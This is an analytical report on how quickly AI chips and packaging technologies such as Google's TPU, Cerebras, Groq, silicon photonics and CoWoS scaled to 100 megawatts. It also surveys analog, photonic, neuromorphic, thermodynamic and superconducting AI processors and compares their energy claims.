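Google has not announced when its TPUs first drew a total of 100 megawatts, but they probably did by about 2023, eight years after the first chip, and possibly a few years earlier. Reaching that total with first-generation TPUs alone would have taken about a million chips, because a server with four of them used 384 watts when busy. Google's engineers wrote in 2023 that the company had deployed dozens of its fourth-generation systems, which have 4,096 chips each. Three dozen would contain about 147,000 chips and draw nearly 60 megawatts, assuming 400 watts per chip including servers and cooling. Older TPUs were still running too, which would have added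 to the total. Google can now reach 100 megawatts with about ten Ironwood systems, which draw nearly 10 megawatts each. In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic agreed to use up to a million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt due in 2026.

### Cerebras

The founders incorporated Cerebras in April 2016 to build a much more unusual chip. AI processors spend a lot of time and energy sending data to one another, so Cerebras leaves the wafer in one piece and makes it a single processor of 46,225 square millimeters, 55 times the area of the largest earlier chips. Cerebras (2026) writes in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that every previous attempt to commercialize such a chip had failed.

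One reason is that a processor of 462 square centimeters is almost certain to have defects. At 0.1 fatal defects per square centimeter, it has about 46 on average, and by the yield formula the chance of having none is exp(−46), or about one in 10²⁰. Cerebras therefore had to assume that every chip would be defective. Its current processor has 900,000 small cores, with spares and connections that route data around broken cores. If each defect disables one core, the chip loses only about one core in 20,000.

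Cerebras used existing manufacturing processes, first at 16 nm and later at 7 and 5 nm. The main addition in the factory was wiring to connect the areas that the scanner exposes separately. Outside the factory, Cerebras engineers had to work out how to power and cool a chip the size of a dinner plate without cracking it. The company delivered its first systems in 2020, four years after it was incorporated.

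By then Cerebras had a working product but few buyers. Its founders write in the prospectus that "the market wasn't ready". Revenue was only $24.6 million in 2022. If each system sold for $2 million, that would be about 12 systems, so 2020 marks a first product more than the start of volume production. Revenue then rose to $78.7 million in 2023, $290.3 million in 2024 and $510 million in 2025.

Most of this growth came from very few customers. The analyst Burke (2026) calculated in *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* that two entities in the United Arab Emirates accounted for 86 percent of revenue. Cerebras first applied to go public in September 2024 but withdrew the application a year later (SiliconANGLE, *AI chip developer Cerebras Systems files to go public*, 2026). It listed its shares in May 2026.

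In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to use 750 megawatts of Cerebras hardware, an order that changed Cerebras's scale. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) reported that Cerebras would install and host the hardware in stages through 2028. Bloomberg's sources valued the deal at more than $10 billion, while the prospectus four months later gave a figure of more than $20 billion. Court documents cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $10 billion deal with Cerebras Systems* show that the two companies had considered a partnership as early as 2017.

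Demand explains more of this nine-year wait than the chip itself does. Cerebras moved to newer processes and improved its software, but it had been selling wafer-sized processors since 2020. By 2025, many people were using AI to write code and do research, and they cared about how fast it answered. A processor that keeps its data on the chip can generate text very quickly, and customers had become willing to pay for that speed.

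Manufacturing is unlikely to delay the OpenAI order either. Cerebras rates its current CS-3 system at about 23 kilowatts, so 750 megawatts could power at most 33,000 systems, each with one wafer-sized chip. Over three years, that requires about 900 good wafers a month, a small order for a leading chipmaker. Cerebras (2026) told investors in August that it had secured the wafers it needed and would increase its manufacturing capacity more than tenfold during the year, with new assembly lines at three contractors.

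Buildings with enough electricity have been harder to get. In August, Cerebras had a little over 600 megawatts of data-center capacity running or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027. By November it had 700 megawatts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Rallies 13% After-Hours* (2026). Much of this capacity was late. CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026) reports that Cerebras could not support a broad rollout of the faster service OpenAI had previewed in August. ServerNews' *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras* (2026) reports that new capacity was due from December, most of it by mid-2027, and that delays of more than 90 days allow a partial cancellation.

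Cerebras has not said how many megawatts of its systems are running. Its prospectus claims more than 100 exaflops of deployed computing, where an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. The company rates a CS-3 at an eighth of an exaflop, so 100 exaflops would take 800 systems, which draw about 18 megawatts before cooling. Older, less efficient systems would raise the total, but in spring 2026 it was probably well below 100 megawatts. If the new buildings open as planned, Cerebras will pass 100 megawatts in 2027 at the latest, about seven years after its first delivery.

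### Groq

Jonathan Ross, an engineer on Google's TPU paper, founded Groq in 2016. Like Cerebras, Groq stores data in fast on-chip memory, but it uses many chips of ordinary size. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) traces the current design to a 2020 conference paper. Groq's software schedules every operation in advance, down to the clock cycle, so the chip never waits unpredictably for data.

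The tradeoff for this speed was a small memory, only 230 megabytes on each of Groq's earlier chips. A 31-billion-parameter language model takes up 31 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so storing it would have required about 135 of those chips. Groq had originally designed the architecture for a kind of neural network common in image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera* (2026). The market had shifted to much larger models by the time demand for AI computing took off.

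Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors, made a $20 billion deal with Groq in December 2025. Sources describe the deal as either an asset purchase or a license, and about 90 percent of Groq's staff were to move to Nvidia. Nvidia presented the Groq 3 chip in March 2026 and announced on 24 August that racks with 256 of these chips were in full production (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase*).

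Groq must have done most of the development before the deal, so the eight months from deal to production leave out most of the time the chip took to develop. Nvidia presented the chip less than three months after the deal, which is less time than a factory needs to make the wafers. By then Samsung was already raising output from about 9,000 to 15,000 wafers and moving from samples to commercial production.

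Nvidia mainly contributed customers and a place for the Groq chip in a larger system. Nvidia's GPUs process the user's request, which takes a lot of computation, and the Groq chips generate the answer, which depends on fast memory. Splitting the work this way makes Groq's small memory less of a problem. The 256 Groq chips in a rack have 128 gigabytes of memory in total, less than half as much as one of Nvidia's newest GPUs. The cloud company Nebius expects to run the first racks later in 2026, and Amazon's cloud business has also announced that it will use the chips.

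Nobody has published how many megawatts of Groq hardware are running. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in March that Groq chips would account for a quarter of the data-center capacity for coding. That would be far more than 100 megawatts, but it was a sales forecast for a product that had not yet shipped.

### Silicon photonics

Inside a data center, optical fibers carry most of the data that travels more than a few meters. A transceiver at each end converts between electrical signals and light. Silicon photonics puts the optical parts of a transceiver on a silicon chip, so factories can make them with lithography and etching instead of assembling them one by one. These chips are used for communication, unlike photonic chips that compute with light.

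The hardest part to make in silicon was a fast modulator, which switches the light on and off to represent data. In one common design, the chip splits a beam into two paths and then joins them again. Voltage changes the density of charge carriers along one path, which changes the silicon's refractive index by a small amount Δn and delays the light. The beams cancel each other when one lags by half a wavelength, which requires a path of length

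L = λ / (2 × Δn)

With a wavelength λ of 1.55 micrometers and a Δn of 0.0001, the path has to be almost 8 millimeters long. An optical device can therefore be many thousands of times longer than a transistor, even if the same factory makes both.

Silicon modulators ran at only about 20 megahertz until 2004, when Intel researchers reported one that exceeded 1 gigahertz. Their device used a thin oxide between two layers of silicon, much like a transistor's gate. The principle had been demonstrated earlier, but the 2004 device was the first fast enough to be of interest for data links.

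Chipmakers could build the light channels with old equipment, since the channels are several hundred nanometers wide. Light sources and detectors were harder. Silicon emits light very poorly, so manufacturers have to attach lasers made of another material, such as indium phosphide. Silicon is also transparent at the wavelengths that fibers carry best, so manufacturers usually grow germanium on the chip to detect the light. This was easier because chipmakers had already learned to handle germanium when making strained silicon.

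Connecting the fiber was another manufacturing problem, and standard chipmaking tools did not solve it. The light-carrying core of a typical fiber is about 9 micrometers wide, while the channel on the chip is less than one, and misaligning them by a micrometer or two can lose much of the light. A chip factory can produce thousands of optical circuits at once, but someone then has to attach and test the fibers on each one.

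Luxtera, an American company founded in 2001, introduced an optical cable with silicon photonic chips in 2007, a development lag of about six years. High-volume sales took longer. Intel did not launch its 100-gigabit transceivers until 2016, 12 years after it demonstrated its fast modulator. By early 2024 Intel had shipped more than 8 million photonic chips, but at about 4 watts per transceiver, these would draw only 32 megawatts in total. The 100-megawatt threshold is therefore a poor measure for a component that mainly connects other hardware.

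The newest step moves the optics even closer to the processors. In an ordinary switch, which directs data between computers, electrical signals cross a circuit board to reach transceivers at the front panel. The signals weaken on the way, especially at higher speeds, so the transceivers need circuits that use a lot of power to restore them. Co-packaged optics put the optical chips in the same package as the switch chip, which shortens this distance to a few centimeters or less.

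Nvidia announced its first switches of this type in March 2025, with one model planned for that year and another for 2026. Broadcom, another maker of switch chips, said in October 2025 that it was shipping its third generation. Nvidia claims the change cuts the power for each 1.6-terabit connection from about 30 watts to 9. With six such connections per processor, a cluster of 100,000 processors would need 5.4 megawatts for its optics instead of 18.

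Operators have reason to hesitate because a failure inside the package could force them to replace the whole switch. If an ordinary transceiver fails, a technician can swap it for another, possibly from a different supplier. Manufacturers reduce the risk by keeping the lasers, which are among the parts most likely to fail, in separate, replaceable modules. Only years of use in large data centers will show whether the rest is reliable enough.

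### Interposers and CoWoS

TSMC uses an interposer to link processors to high-bandwidth memory in a technology it calls CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". The company mounts finished chips on a wafer of interposers, cuts the wafer apart and attaches each piece to a larger base. The interposer needs no transistors and an old production line can make it, but the factory has to etch vertical connections through it and keep the thin, wide assembly from warping.

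The first customer, Xilinx, made reprogrammable chips and wanted a product too large to manufacture in one piece at a good yield. It did not need fast memory. If the product needed 6 square centimeters of silicon from a new process with 0.5 fatal defects per square centimeter, a single chip would have a yield of exp(−3), or 5 percent. Four chips of 1.5 square centimeters would each have a yield of 47 percent, and Xilinx could test them before joining four good ones on an interposer.

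TSMC started work on the technology around 2009, and Xilinx's product reached volume production in about 2012, so development took roughly three years. But the product was expensive and sold in small numbers. Chiang Shang-yi, who ran TSMC's research and development at the time, later recalled that Xilinx was the only customer and bought about 50 wafers a month.

Demand began to grow in 2016, when Nvidia used CoWoS to put high-bandwidth memory next to its P100 processor. It is uncertain when such processors reached a total of 100 megawatts, but the date can be estimated roughly from Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's data-center business had revenue of about $2.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2019. If half of that came from CoWoS processors priced at $10,000 each, Nvidia sold about 145,000 of them. At 600 watts each, including a share of the server and cooling, they would draw 87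 megawatts. Adding earlier sales suggests that CoWoS reached data-center scale in about 2018, six years after its first product.

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, TSMC could not expand CoWoS capacity fast enough to meet demand for AI processors. Industry analysts estimate that capacity roughly doubled every year, from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 35,000 and 40,000 a year later and between 70,000 and 80,000 at the end of 2025. In August 2026, Cerebras advertised that its systems need neither CoWoS nor high-bandwidth memory, both of which were in short supply.

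CoWoS capacity is a bottleneck, but at 75,000 wafers a month, TSMC could still make enough interposers for 100 megawatts of large AI processors in two and a half days. That is about 100,000 processors, which require 6,250 wafers if each wafer provides interposers for 16. CoWoS took about six years to reach its first 100 megawatts mostly because few customers wanted it.

### What made some cases faster?

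The table shows how long each technology took to reach a first product and then 100 megawatts of installed hardware. Most of the 100-megawatt dates are estimates, because companies rarely publish the total power of the hardware they have installed.

| Technology | Start of program | First product | Development lag (years) | 100 megawatts installed | Scale-up time (years) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
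| Google's TPU | 2013 | 2015 | 1.25 | by about 2023 | 8 or less |
| CoWoS | about 2009 | about 2012 | about 3 | about 2018 | about 6 |
| Cerebras | 2016 | 2020 | 4 | probably by 2027 | about 7 |
| Groq | 2016 | about 2020 | about 4 | not known | not known |
| Silicon photonic transceivers | 2001 | 2007 | about 6 | not comparable | not comparable |

Development took longer when engineers had to change more than the circuit design. Google needed little beyond a new chip on a plug-in card. Cerebras also had to invent ways to power, cool and package its processor, and silicon photonics required new devices, lasers and fiber connections. All five lags are still close to or below the six years that SK hynix took to develop high-bandwidth memory, and far below the 22 years for EUV lithography.

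Google's lead is less clear in the second phase. It had a customer from the first day, but its need for AI computing was still small in 2015, and it may have taken as long as eight years to install 100 megawatts. CoWoS and Cerebras had products years before many people wanted them. Once demand arrived, CoWoS capacity doubled every year, and Cerebras planned a tenfold increase in a single year. The scale-up times of six to eight years therefore reflect when AI became popular more than how quickly a company can build hardware.

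Many other chips did worse than these, but this table, like the earlier table of nine technologies, leaves out the failures. The British company Graphcore, for example, was founded in 2016 and designed AI processors that TSMC manufactured on standard processes. It raised about $700 million but never found enough customers, and the Japanese investor SoftBank bought it in 2024.

Demand for AI chips already exists, so a new one that goes on sale in 2026 could plausibly reach 100 megawatts in less than six years. Its maker would still need software that customers can use without rewriting their programs, and data centers to house the hardware. Cerebras had $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026 and OpenAI as a customer, but it was still waiting for data centers in November.

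## How far have today's unconventional AI chips come?

Google, Cerebras and Groq arranged conventional transistors in new ways. Developers of unconventional AI hardware want to use physical processes for part of the arithmetic. Some add numbers by merging electric currents or beams of light, and others use the random noise that engineers usually try to suppress. None of the developers below has shown that it sells a chip for data-center AI in large numbers. Most have a working circuit or a test chip, and a few offer early products.

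How much new manufacturing a chip needs has a large effect on how far it still has to go. Three classes cover the current designs:

- Standard process: a contract chipmaker can build the chip with materials and steps it already offers to other customers.
- Standard process with added materials: most of the chip is ordinary, but the factory has to add a material that few or none of its other products contain.
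- New production line: the basic device is made of different materials from an ordinary chip, so most of the process has to be developed separately.

The first demonstrations of unconventional AI chips are harder to date than those of the FinFET or 3D NAND, because nobody knows yet which version will be manufactured. The dates below are for the earliest known device that worked on the same principle as today's chips.

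### Analog in-memory computing

A neural network's weights are the numbers it has learned, and they stay fixed while it is in use. A digital processor keeps fetching them from memory, which costs time and energy. An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the conductance G of a memory cell in a grid and applies the inputs as voltages V to the rows. Each cell passes a current of G × V, and the currents in a column flow into the same wire, where they add up:

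I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ

One column multiplies a list of numbers and adds the results in a single step. A converter at the end of the wire turns the current back into a digital number.

In analog AI chips, the converters between digital and analog signals use much of the energy. A grid of N by N cells does N² multiplications but needs only N input and N output conversions, so the conversion energy per multiplication is (E_in + E_out) / N, where E_in and E_out are the energies of one input and one output conversion. If every conversion took 2 picojoules, this would be 0.031 picojoules in a grid of 128 by 128 and 0.004 in one of 1,000 by 1,000. But a larger grid also produces larger sums, which need more precise converters to record exactly. The exact sum of 1,000 products of 4-bit numbers takes about 18 bits, and a converter that precise would use far more energy. Designers therefore choose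 a coarser converter and accept some error.

Intel presented an analog in-memory computing chip, ETANN, in 1989. It stored 10,240 weights as electric charge in cells like those in flash memory and used analog circuits for multiplication. Intel offered it for sale, but it never sold widely. In the 37 years since that presentation, no analog in-memory chip for AI has reached volume production.

Mythic, an American company founded in 2012, also uses flash cells. In 2021 it introduced a 40 nm processor rated at 25 trillion operations per second at three to four watts. It ran out of money in late 2022 and recovered with new investors. For its next chips, Mythic has licensed a memory cell that chip factories already make at 40 and 28 nm, according to Microchip Technology's *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* (2026). The cell holds 8 bits, or 256 levels, with a current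 of a few nanoamperes. If the largest current is 5 nanoamperes, neighboring levels differ by about 120 electrons per microsecond, so a small change in temperature or voltage can matter. Elektroniktidningen's *Honda undersöker analog AI för fordon* explains that Mythic trains each chip with its temperature and voltage as part of the input. This may solve the problem but adds work for every chip sold.

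Mythic is aiming for 120 trillion operations per second per watt with its new chips, and claims they will use one percent of the energy of today's GPUs (Mythic (2026)). Both figures are for unfinished products. In May 2026 Mythic announced that it had bought Videantis, a German designer of digital processors. Harold (2026), in *Mythic and Videantis*, describes the result as a combination of analog and digital computing. Mythic's *Accelerate AI Innovation Today* lists four products, but the list doesn't show how many chips the company has shipped.

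Mythic's most specific production date comes from a project with the carmaker Honda. Mythic expects prototypes in test vehicles by the late 2020s or early 2030s and production shortly afterwards. Honda (2026) more cautiously described research and development, and said it had invested to follow Mythic's technology closely and respond flexibly to future changes. Elektroniktidningen also noted that Honda does not explicitly promise a production chip. Honda's statement is the better guide because Honda will decide whether the chip goes into a car.

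EnCharge AI, which grew out of a laboratory at Princeton University, avoids small currents by computing with electric charge on capacitors. A capacitor's value depends mainly on the size and spacing of its metal plates, which factories control well. Peddie (2026), in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, dates the decisive laboratory result to 2017. EnCharge announced its EN100 chip in May 2025, and the trade press reports that it uses a 16 nm process. By November 2026 the company had filled one early-access program and opened another, but it had not announced any shipments or published a price or benchmarks. Peddie classifies the chip as "pre-volume".

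The EN100's ratings show how much an analog chip's efficiency depends on the parts outside its analog circuits. EnCharge claims 200 trillion operations per second at 8.25 watts, or about 24 trillion per watt. Its chief executive says published analog chips reach 150 trillion per watt for the matrix multiplication alone. At EnCharge's ratings, a trillion operations take about 41 millijoules, and if the 150 trillion figure applies to the EN100, the multiplication accounts for only about 7 of those. Even if the multiplication used no energy, the chip would then reach only about 29 trillion per watt.

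That would still be several times better than Nvidia's B200 processor, which is rated at about 4.5 trillion 8-bit operations per watt. But the B200's 1,000 watts also power memory with more than 100 times the EN100's bandwidth. A large model does not fit in the EN100's computing arrays, so its weights must be read from ordinary memory at 68 gigabytes per second. Peddie calculates that at that rate, a model with 7 billion 8-bit parameters could produce at most about 10 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. EnCharge is aiming at laptops, robots and defense equipment more than data centers.

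The best peer-reviewed results come from IBM, which stores weights in phase-change memory. An electrical pulse melts or crystallizes a tiny volume of material, changing its conductance. In 2023, Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues described a 14 nm chip with 64 analog cores that recognized small pictures from a standard test set with 92.8 percent accuracy. It performed matrix multiplications at up to 9.8 trillion operations per second per watt in a low-precision mode and 2.5 trillion in a more precise one. The same year, another IBM team ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights across five chips and reported up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt for its chip. IBM's own researchers ran both tests, and the company has not promised a production date for the technology.

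The conductance of phase-change cells also falls roughly in proportion to t^(−ν), where t is the time since programming. With a typical ν of 0.05, conductance after a year is about half what it was after one minute. IBM can correct most of this decline by rescaling the results, but not the differences between cells.

TetraMem, a Silicon Valley startup, uses resistive memory. It has made its chip in TSMC's 22 nm process and planned to provide samples in the second half of 2026, according to Evertiq's *TetraMem announces 22nm RRAM analog IMC SoC milestone* (2026). The chip is intended for small uses, such as audio processing and wearable devices.

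The Chinese company Anatrix has built an analog chip that solves matrix equations rather than multiplying matrices. Its circuit settles into a state that represents the answer. Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip* reports that the chip completed tape-out in October 2026 and solved an equation in under 100 nanoseconds. Tape-out normally means sending the finished design to the factory, and making wafers takes about three months. The test results appeared in November, so either "tape-out" here refers to finished chips or Anatrix tested an earlier version. The company ran the tests itself, and its claimed savings of 56 and 92 percent apply to one step in training two AI models.

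### Photonic processors

A photonic processor represents numbers by the strength or phase of laser light. Many designs use interferometers, which split a beam in two and rejoin it, as a silicon modulator does. If one half lags by a phase difference φ, a share cos²(φ/2) of the light leaves through one exit and the rest through another, so choosing φ sets a weight. A mesh of interferometers can mix many beams and so multiply a list of numbers by a matrix.

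Researchers built optical neural networks from separate parts long before they could put them on a chip. In 1985, Farhat, Psaltis and colleagues ran a network of 32 artificial neurons using light-emitting diodes and detectors. Today's companies make integrated circuits, so the more relevant first demonstration is *Deep Learning with Coherent Nanophotonic Circuits* (Shen, Harris and colleagues, 2016). Their chip, made at a silicon photonics foundry, had 56 interferometers. They used it as a network with four neurons per layer to distinguish four spoken vowels.

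The chip identified 138 of 180 recordings correctly (77 percent), while a simulation without the chip's errors identified 165 (92 percent). An ordinary computer had trained the network. Electronics also applied the nonlinear function between the network's layers, because the chip had no optical part for it.

Shen later founded Lightelligence, and Harris founded Lightmatter. Science News' *New computer chips do math with light* reported that both companies described much larger processors in *Nature* on 9 April 2025. Until then, photonic processors had managed only simple demonstrations, according to heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) describes Lightelligence's machine, which worked on optimization problems, where a quick answer matters more than high precision.

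In *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration*, Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues (2025) ran recognizable AI models on Lightmatter's processor: ResNet, which classifies images; BERT, which processes text; and a program that learns Atari games. The processor has four photonic cores of 128 by 128 units, according to Physics World, and about a million photonic components in all. Lightmatter reports in *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) that the processor came close to the accuracy of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic without the models being retrained.

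Achieving that accuracy took a lot of electronics. The processor gives each block of numbers a common scale factor, so that small values don't disappear next to large ones elsewhere in the network. It also amplifies the analog result before converting it to digital form. Amplifying the result eightfold recovers three bits that the converter would otherwise lose, but it cuts off values that are too large. Temperature changes disturb the light, so control circuits have to stabilize each of the million components.

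The processor performs 65.5 trillion operations per second with 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. Its four cores do 131,072 operations per step, which implies 500 million steps per second. Shen and colleagues had assumed that detectors could work at 100 billion steps per second. In 2016 they also estimated that digital processors used 1 picojoule per operation, excluding data movement, and expected optics to do at least a thousand times better. Nine years later, the most advanced photonic processor used about 1.2 picojoules per operation, close to their estimate for digital chips.

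The comparison is a little unfair to both sides. The 2016 estimate was for a network that kept its signals as light between layers, whereas Lightmatter's processor converts between light and electricity at every layer. Lightmatter's figure covers a complete processor package, including the control chips, but apparently not the host computer or cooling. If the 78 watts exclude the laser's power supply, the total is higher, because a laser that turns 10 to 20 percent of its input power into light needs 8 to 16 watts of electricity to emit 1.6 watts of light.

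Google's first TPU, a digital chip from 2015, did better by this measure. It drew about 40 watts when busy and had a peak rate of 92 trillion operations per second, or 2.3 trillion per watt, compared with 0.8 trillion for Lightmatter's processor, though the TPU used a simpler 8-bit format. The peer-reviewed evidence so far shows that a photonic processor can run real AI models accurately, but not that it has an energy advantage.

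Lightmatter describes its photonic processor as research and says that it is "fully committed" to connecting chips with light. The company's later history fits this. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* lists manufacturing partnerships in 2024 and production hardware for optical links in 2025, and the products the company showed in October 2026 were also links (Lightmatter (2026)). It has published no production date for the photonic processor. The photonic processors in a rack of eight servers, with eight processors each, would draw about 5 kilowatts, so it would take nearly 20,000 such racks to draw 100 megawatts.

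The German company Q.ANT is closer to selling photonic processors. It makes its chips with thin-film lithium niobate, a crystal whose refractive index changes quickly when a voltage is applied. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich installed Q.ANT's servers in 2025, and the cloud company IONOS now gives developers access to the hardware in a pilot project. In November 2026 Q.ANT introduced its NPU Gen 2+ and promised commercial systems for the second half of 2027.

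The new processor computes Fourier transforms, which break a signal down into waves of different frequencies. Light does this naturally when it passes through a lens. Q.ANT paired the processor with an AMD GPU to run a language model in which a Fourier transform replaces an attention layer, the part that relates each word to the others. The company says this is the first language model to run using optics in this way. It mentioned only potential energy savings and gave no measured comparison with the GPU alone.

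Such a comparison depends on whether the changed model still performs as well and how much work the optics save. Lee-Thorp, Ainslie and colleagues tried the same substitution on digital hardware in *FNet* (2021) and kept 92 to 97 percent of BERT's accuracy on a standard language test. Digital computers already use a fast method that needs roughly N × log₂ N steps for N values. For 4,096 values, this is about 49,000 steps instead of the 16.8 million of a direct calculation, so most of the saving is available without optics.

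Neurophos, in Texas, promises the largest gain but has published the fewest hardware results. Ordinary photonic modulators are about 2 millimeters long, which limits how many fit on a chip. Neurophos says its modulators are 10,000 times smaller and suitable for standard chip factories. The first product would have a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 units running at 56 gigahertz and perform 470,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second at 1 to 2 kilowatts, according to Jacobs in *Startup claims light-based chip could deliver 10x Nvidia's performance at similar power*.

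Counted the same way as for the TPU, a grid of that size would do 112,000 trillion operations per second, about a quarter of Neurophos's figure. The company may be using several colors of light at once or counting operations differently, but Jacobs does not explain the gap. All of Neurophos's performance figures are projections. The company was still building a proof-of-concept chip with the $110 million it raised in January 2026, although one of its investors, quoted in Verdict's *Neurophos raises $110m in Series A for exaflop-scale photonic AI chips*, already spoke of a "working proof of concept". Neurophos expects to ship no chips before 2028, and then only thousands.

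University groups are trying other combinations of materials. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* describes a small core with two lithium niobate modulators and a compound-semiconductor laser. The core classified images of 112 by 112 pixels and could be trained on the chip, but it performs only 0.12 trillion operations per second, about 1/500 of Lightmatter's rate.

### Neuromorphic chips

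Neuromorphic chips imitate the way nerve cells exchange short pulses, called spikes. Each artificial neuron keeps a running total V, which slowly decays and rises when spikes arrive:

V(next) = a × V + sum of the weights of all inputs that just spiked

Here a is slightly less than 1. When V passes a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets. Neurons that receive no spikes need almost no computation, so the chip saves energy when only a few neurons are active. In large language models, most neurons are normally active, which removes much of this advantage unless engineers redesign the model.

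Mahowald and Douglas published an analog silicon neuron in 1991. The largest current brain-inspired machines are digital, and are unconventional mainly in how they organize computation. Intel introduced its Loihi research chip in 2017 and Loihi 2 in 2021, making both with its own advanced manufacturing processes. SpiNNaker2, from the universities of Dresden and Manchester, has 152 small processor cores per chip and is made with GlobalFoundries' 22 nm process.

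Outsiders have tested neuromorphic chips more thoroughly than any other kind described here. In 2024, Sandia National Laboratories in the United States received Hala Point, a machine with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. Theilman and Aimone of Sandia showed in 2025 that Loihi 2 can solve equations used in engineering simulations. The evidence is weaker for language models. Abreu, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) adapted a model with 370 million parameters to Loihi 2 and reported up to three times the speed at half the energy of comparable models on a small GPU, but they called the results preliminary.

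Intel claims more than 15 trillion operations per second per watt for Hala Point. It measured this on an artificial network fed with random noise, after removing nine of every ten connections, so the figure is a poor guide to the machine's efficiency on useful work. Hala Point draws at most 2.6 kilowatts, so it would take more than 38,000 such machines to draw 100 megawatts. The SpiNNaker2 machine in Dresden is designed for about 35,000 chips and would use less than 0.2 megawatts even at 5 watts per chip.

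Manufacturing is not holding neuromorphic chips back. Intel has treated Loihi as a research chip and has not promised a volume product. BrainChip, an Australian company, has sold small neuromorphic chips for sensors since about 2022, but its revenue in 2024 was less than $1 million.

### Thermodynamic and probabilistic chips

Some AI models produce an image or a text by drawing random samples from a complicated probability distribution. A digital computer has to calculate random numbers for this, while a thermodynamic chip gets them from electrical noise. Its basic element is often a probabilistic bit, which keeps switching between 0 and 1. An input I controls how often it is 1:

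probability of 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−I))

When many such bits influence one another, the chip visits low-energy states more often than high-energy ones. Engineers choose the connections so that the states visited most often are good answers.

A group at Bell Communications Research reported a small learning chip of this type, with built-in noise amplifiers, in 1989. Borders, Camsari and colleagues built a newer version from eight unstable magnetic elements in 2019 and used it to factor numbers up to 945. The 1989 chip is the better starting point for measuring development time at companies that get their randomness from ordinary transistors.

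Extropic, an American startup, showed a test chip and a development kit in 2025 and planned to give early users a larger chip, Z1, in 2026. The company's best-known claim is a 10,000-fold energy saving over GPUs. The figure comes from a 2025 paper by its researchers, who simulated a future chip producing small, simple pictures of clothing. They estimated the chip's energy use from a model of its circuits, so the figure is a projection for an easy task rather than a measurement of a complete system.

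Normal Computing, also American, uses connected oscillators with added noise. If a matrix A describes the connections, the covariance of the voltages eventually becomes proportional to A⁻¹, the inverse of the matrix. Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues published a peer-reviewed test with eight such oscillators on a circuit board, which drew random samples and inverted small matrices. The test confirmed the principle but did not show a speed advantage, since an ordinary computer inverts a matrix of that size in microseconds. The company announced the tape-out of its first chip, CN101, in August 2025, with successors planned for 2026 and around the end of 2027.

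### Superconducting and reversible logic

Superconducting and reversible chips are designed to reduce the energy that ordinary transistors lose when they switch. Superconductors carry current without resistance. Superconducting chips use Josephson junctions as switches, each made of two superconductors separated by a very thin barrier. When the current through a junction exceeds a limit, the junction emits a voltage pulse of fixed size, which can represent a 1. At a current of 0.1 milliamperes, switching a junction once uses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

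The chip has to stay at about 4 kelvins, and removing heat at that temperature is expensive. The theoretical minimum for each watt of heat is

(300 − 4) / 4 = 74 watts

and large real refrigerators need about 300. With cooling, the switching event costs 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, so most of the advantage disappears. A published energy figure for a superconducting chip therefore means little without its cooling.

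Juri Matisoo of IBM described a working superconducting logic element in 1967. IBM tried to build a computer from such elements but gave up in 1983, partly because it could not make the memory well enough. The most advanced processor in the research literature may be MANA, which Ayala and colleagues at Yokohama National University presented in 2020. It has about 20,000 junctions, while Lightmatter's package has 50 billion transistors. The team estimated that its logic would use about 80 times less energy than ordinary transistors, including the energy for cooling. They tested a few simple operations but no AI workload.

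Snowcap Compute, an American startup, launched publicly in June 2025 with $23 million. It claimed that its future systems would do about 25 times as much work per watt as the best chips then available, even counting the power used for cooling. Snowcap planned to have a first basic chip by the end of 2026 but gave no firm date for complete systems. Its chips use niobium titanium nitride, which tolerates more heat during manufacturing than the niobium in older designs and is better suited to the wafers and tools in modern factories.

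Reversible chips use ordinary transistors at ordinary temperatures. A normal circuit charges a wire to represent a 1 and later throws that energy away as heat. If the voltage rises slowly, over a time T, the loss is only about

(RC / T) × C × V²

where R is the resistance and C the capacitance of the wire. Taking ten times as long cuts the loss to a tenth. The circuit can then return most of the energy to its power supply, provided it doesn't erase information on the way. The price is speed, so a reversible chip needs more circuits to do the same work in the same time.

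Researchers built energy-recovering circuits in the early 1990s, and an MIT group completed a simple reversible processor in 1999. Vaire Computing, a British startup, has since made a 22 nm test chip and reported that the chip recovered part of its energy. Vaire told IEEE Spectrum that it was aiming for an AI processor in 2027 and that its long-term goal of a 4,000-fold improvement was probably 10 to 15 years away. The company's published tests cover small circuits and no AI workloads.

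### What the energy figures include

The published figures below are in trillions of operations per second per watt. They are hard to compare because developers leave out different parts of the system. They also use different levels of precision, and an operation with fewer bits takes less energy.

| Hardware | Figure | Evidence | Workload behind the figure | Included in the power |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
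| Lightmatter's photonic processor | 0.8 | peer-reviewed | peak rate; ran ResNet, BERT and Atari | conversion, but apparently not host or cooling |
| IBM's 64-core analog chip | 2.5–9.8 | peer-reviewed | matrix multiplication | conversion and on-chip weights, but no external memory or cooling |
| EnCharge's EN100 | 24 | company claim | none published | probably the whole card, without cooling |
| Intel's Hala Point | 15 | company claim | artificial network with random inputs | chips and on-chip memory, but probably not cooling |
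| Mythic's next chips | 120 | company target | none published | not stated |
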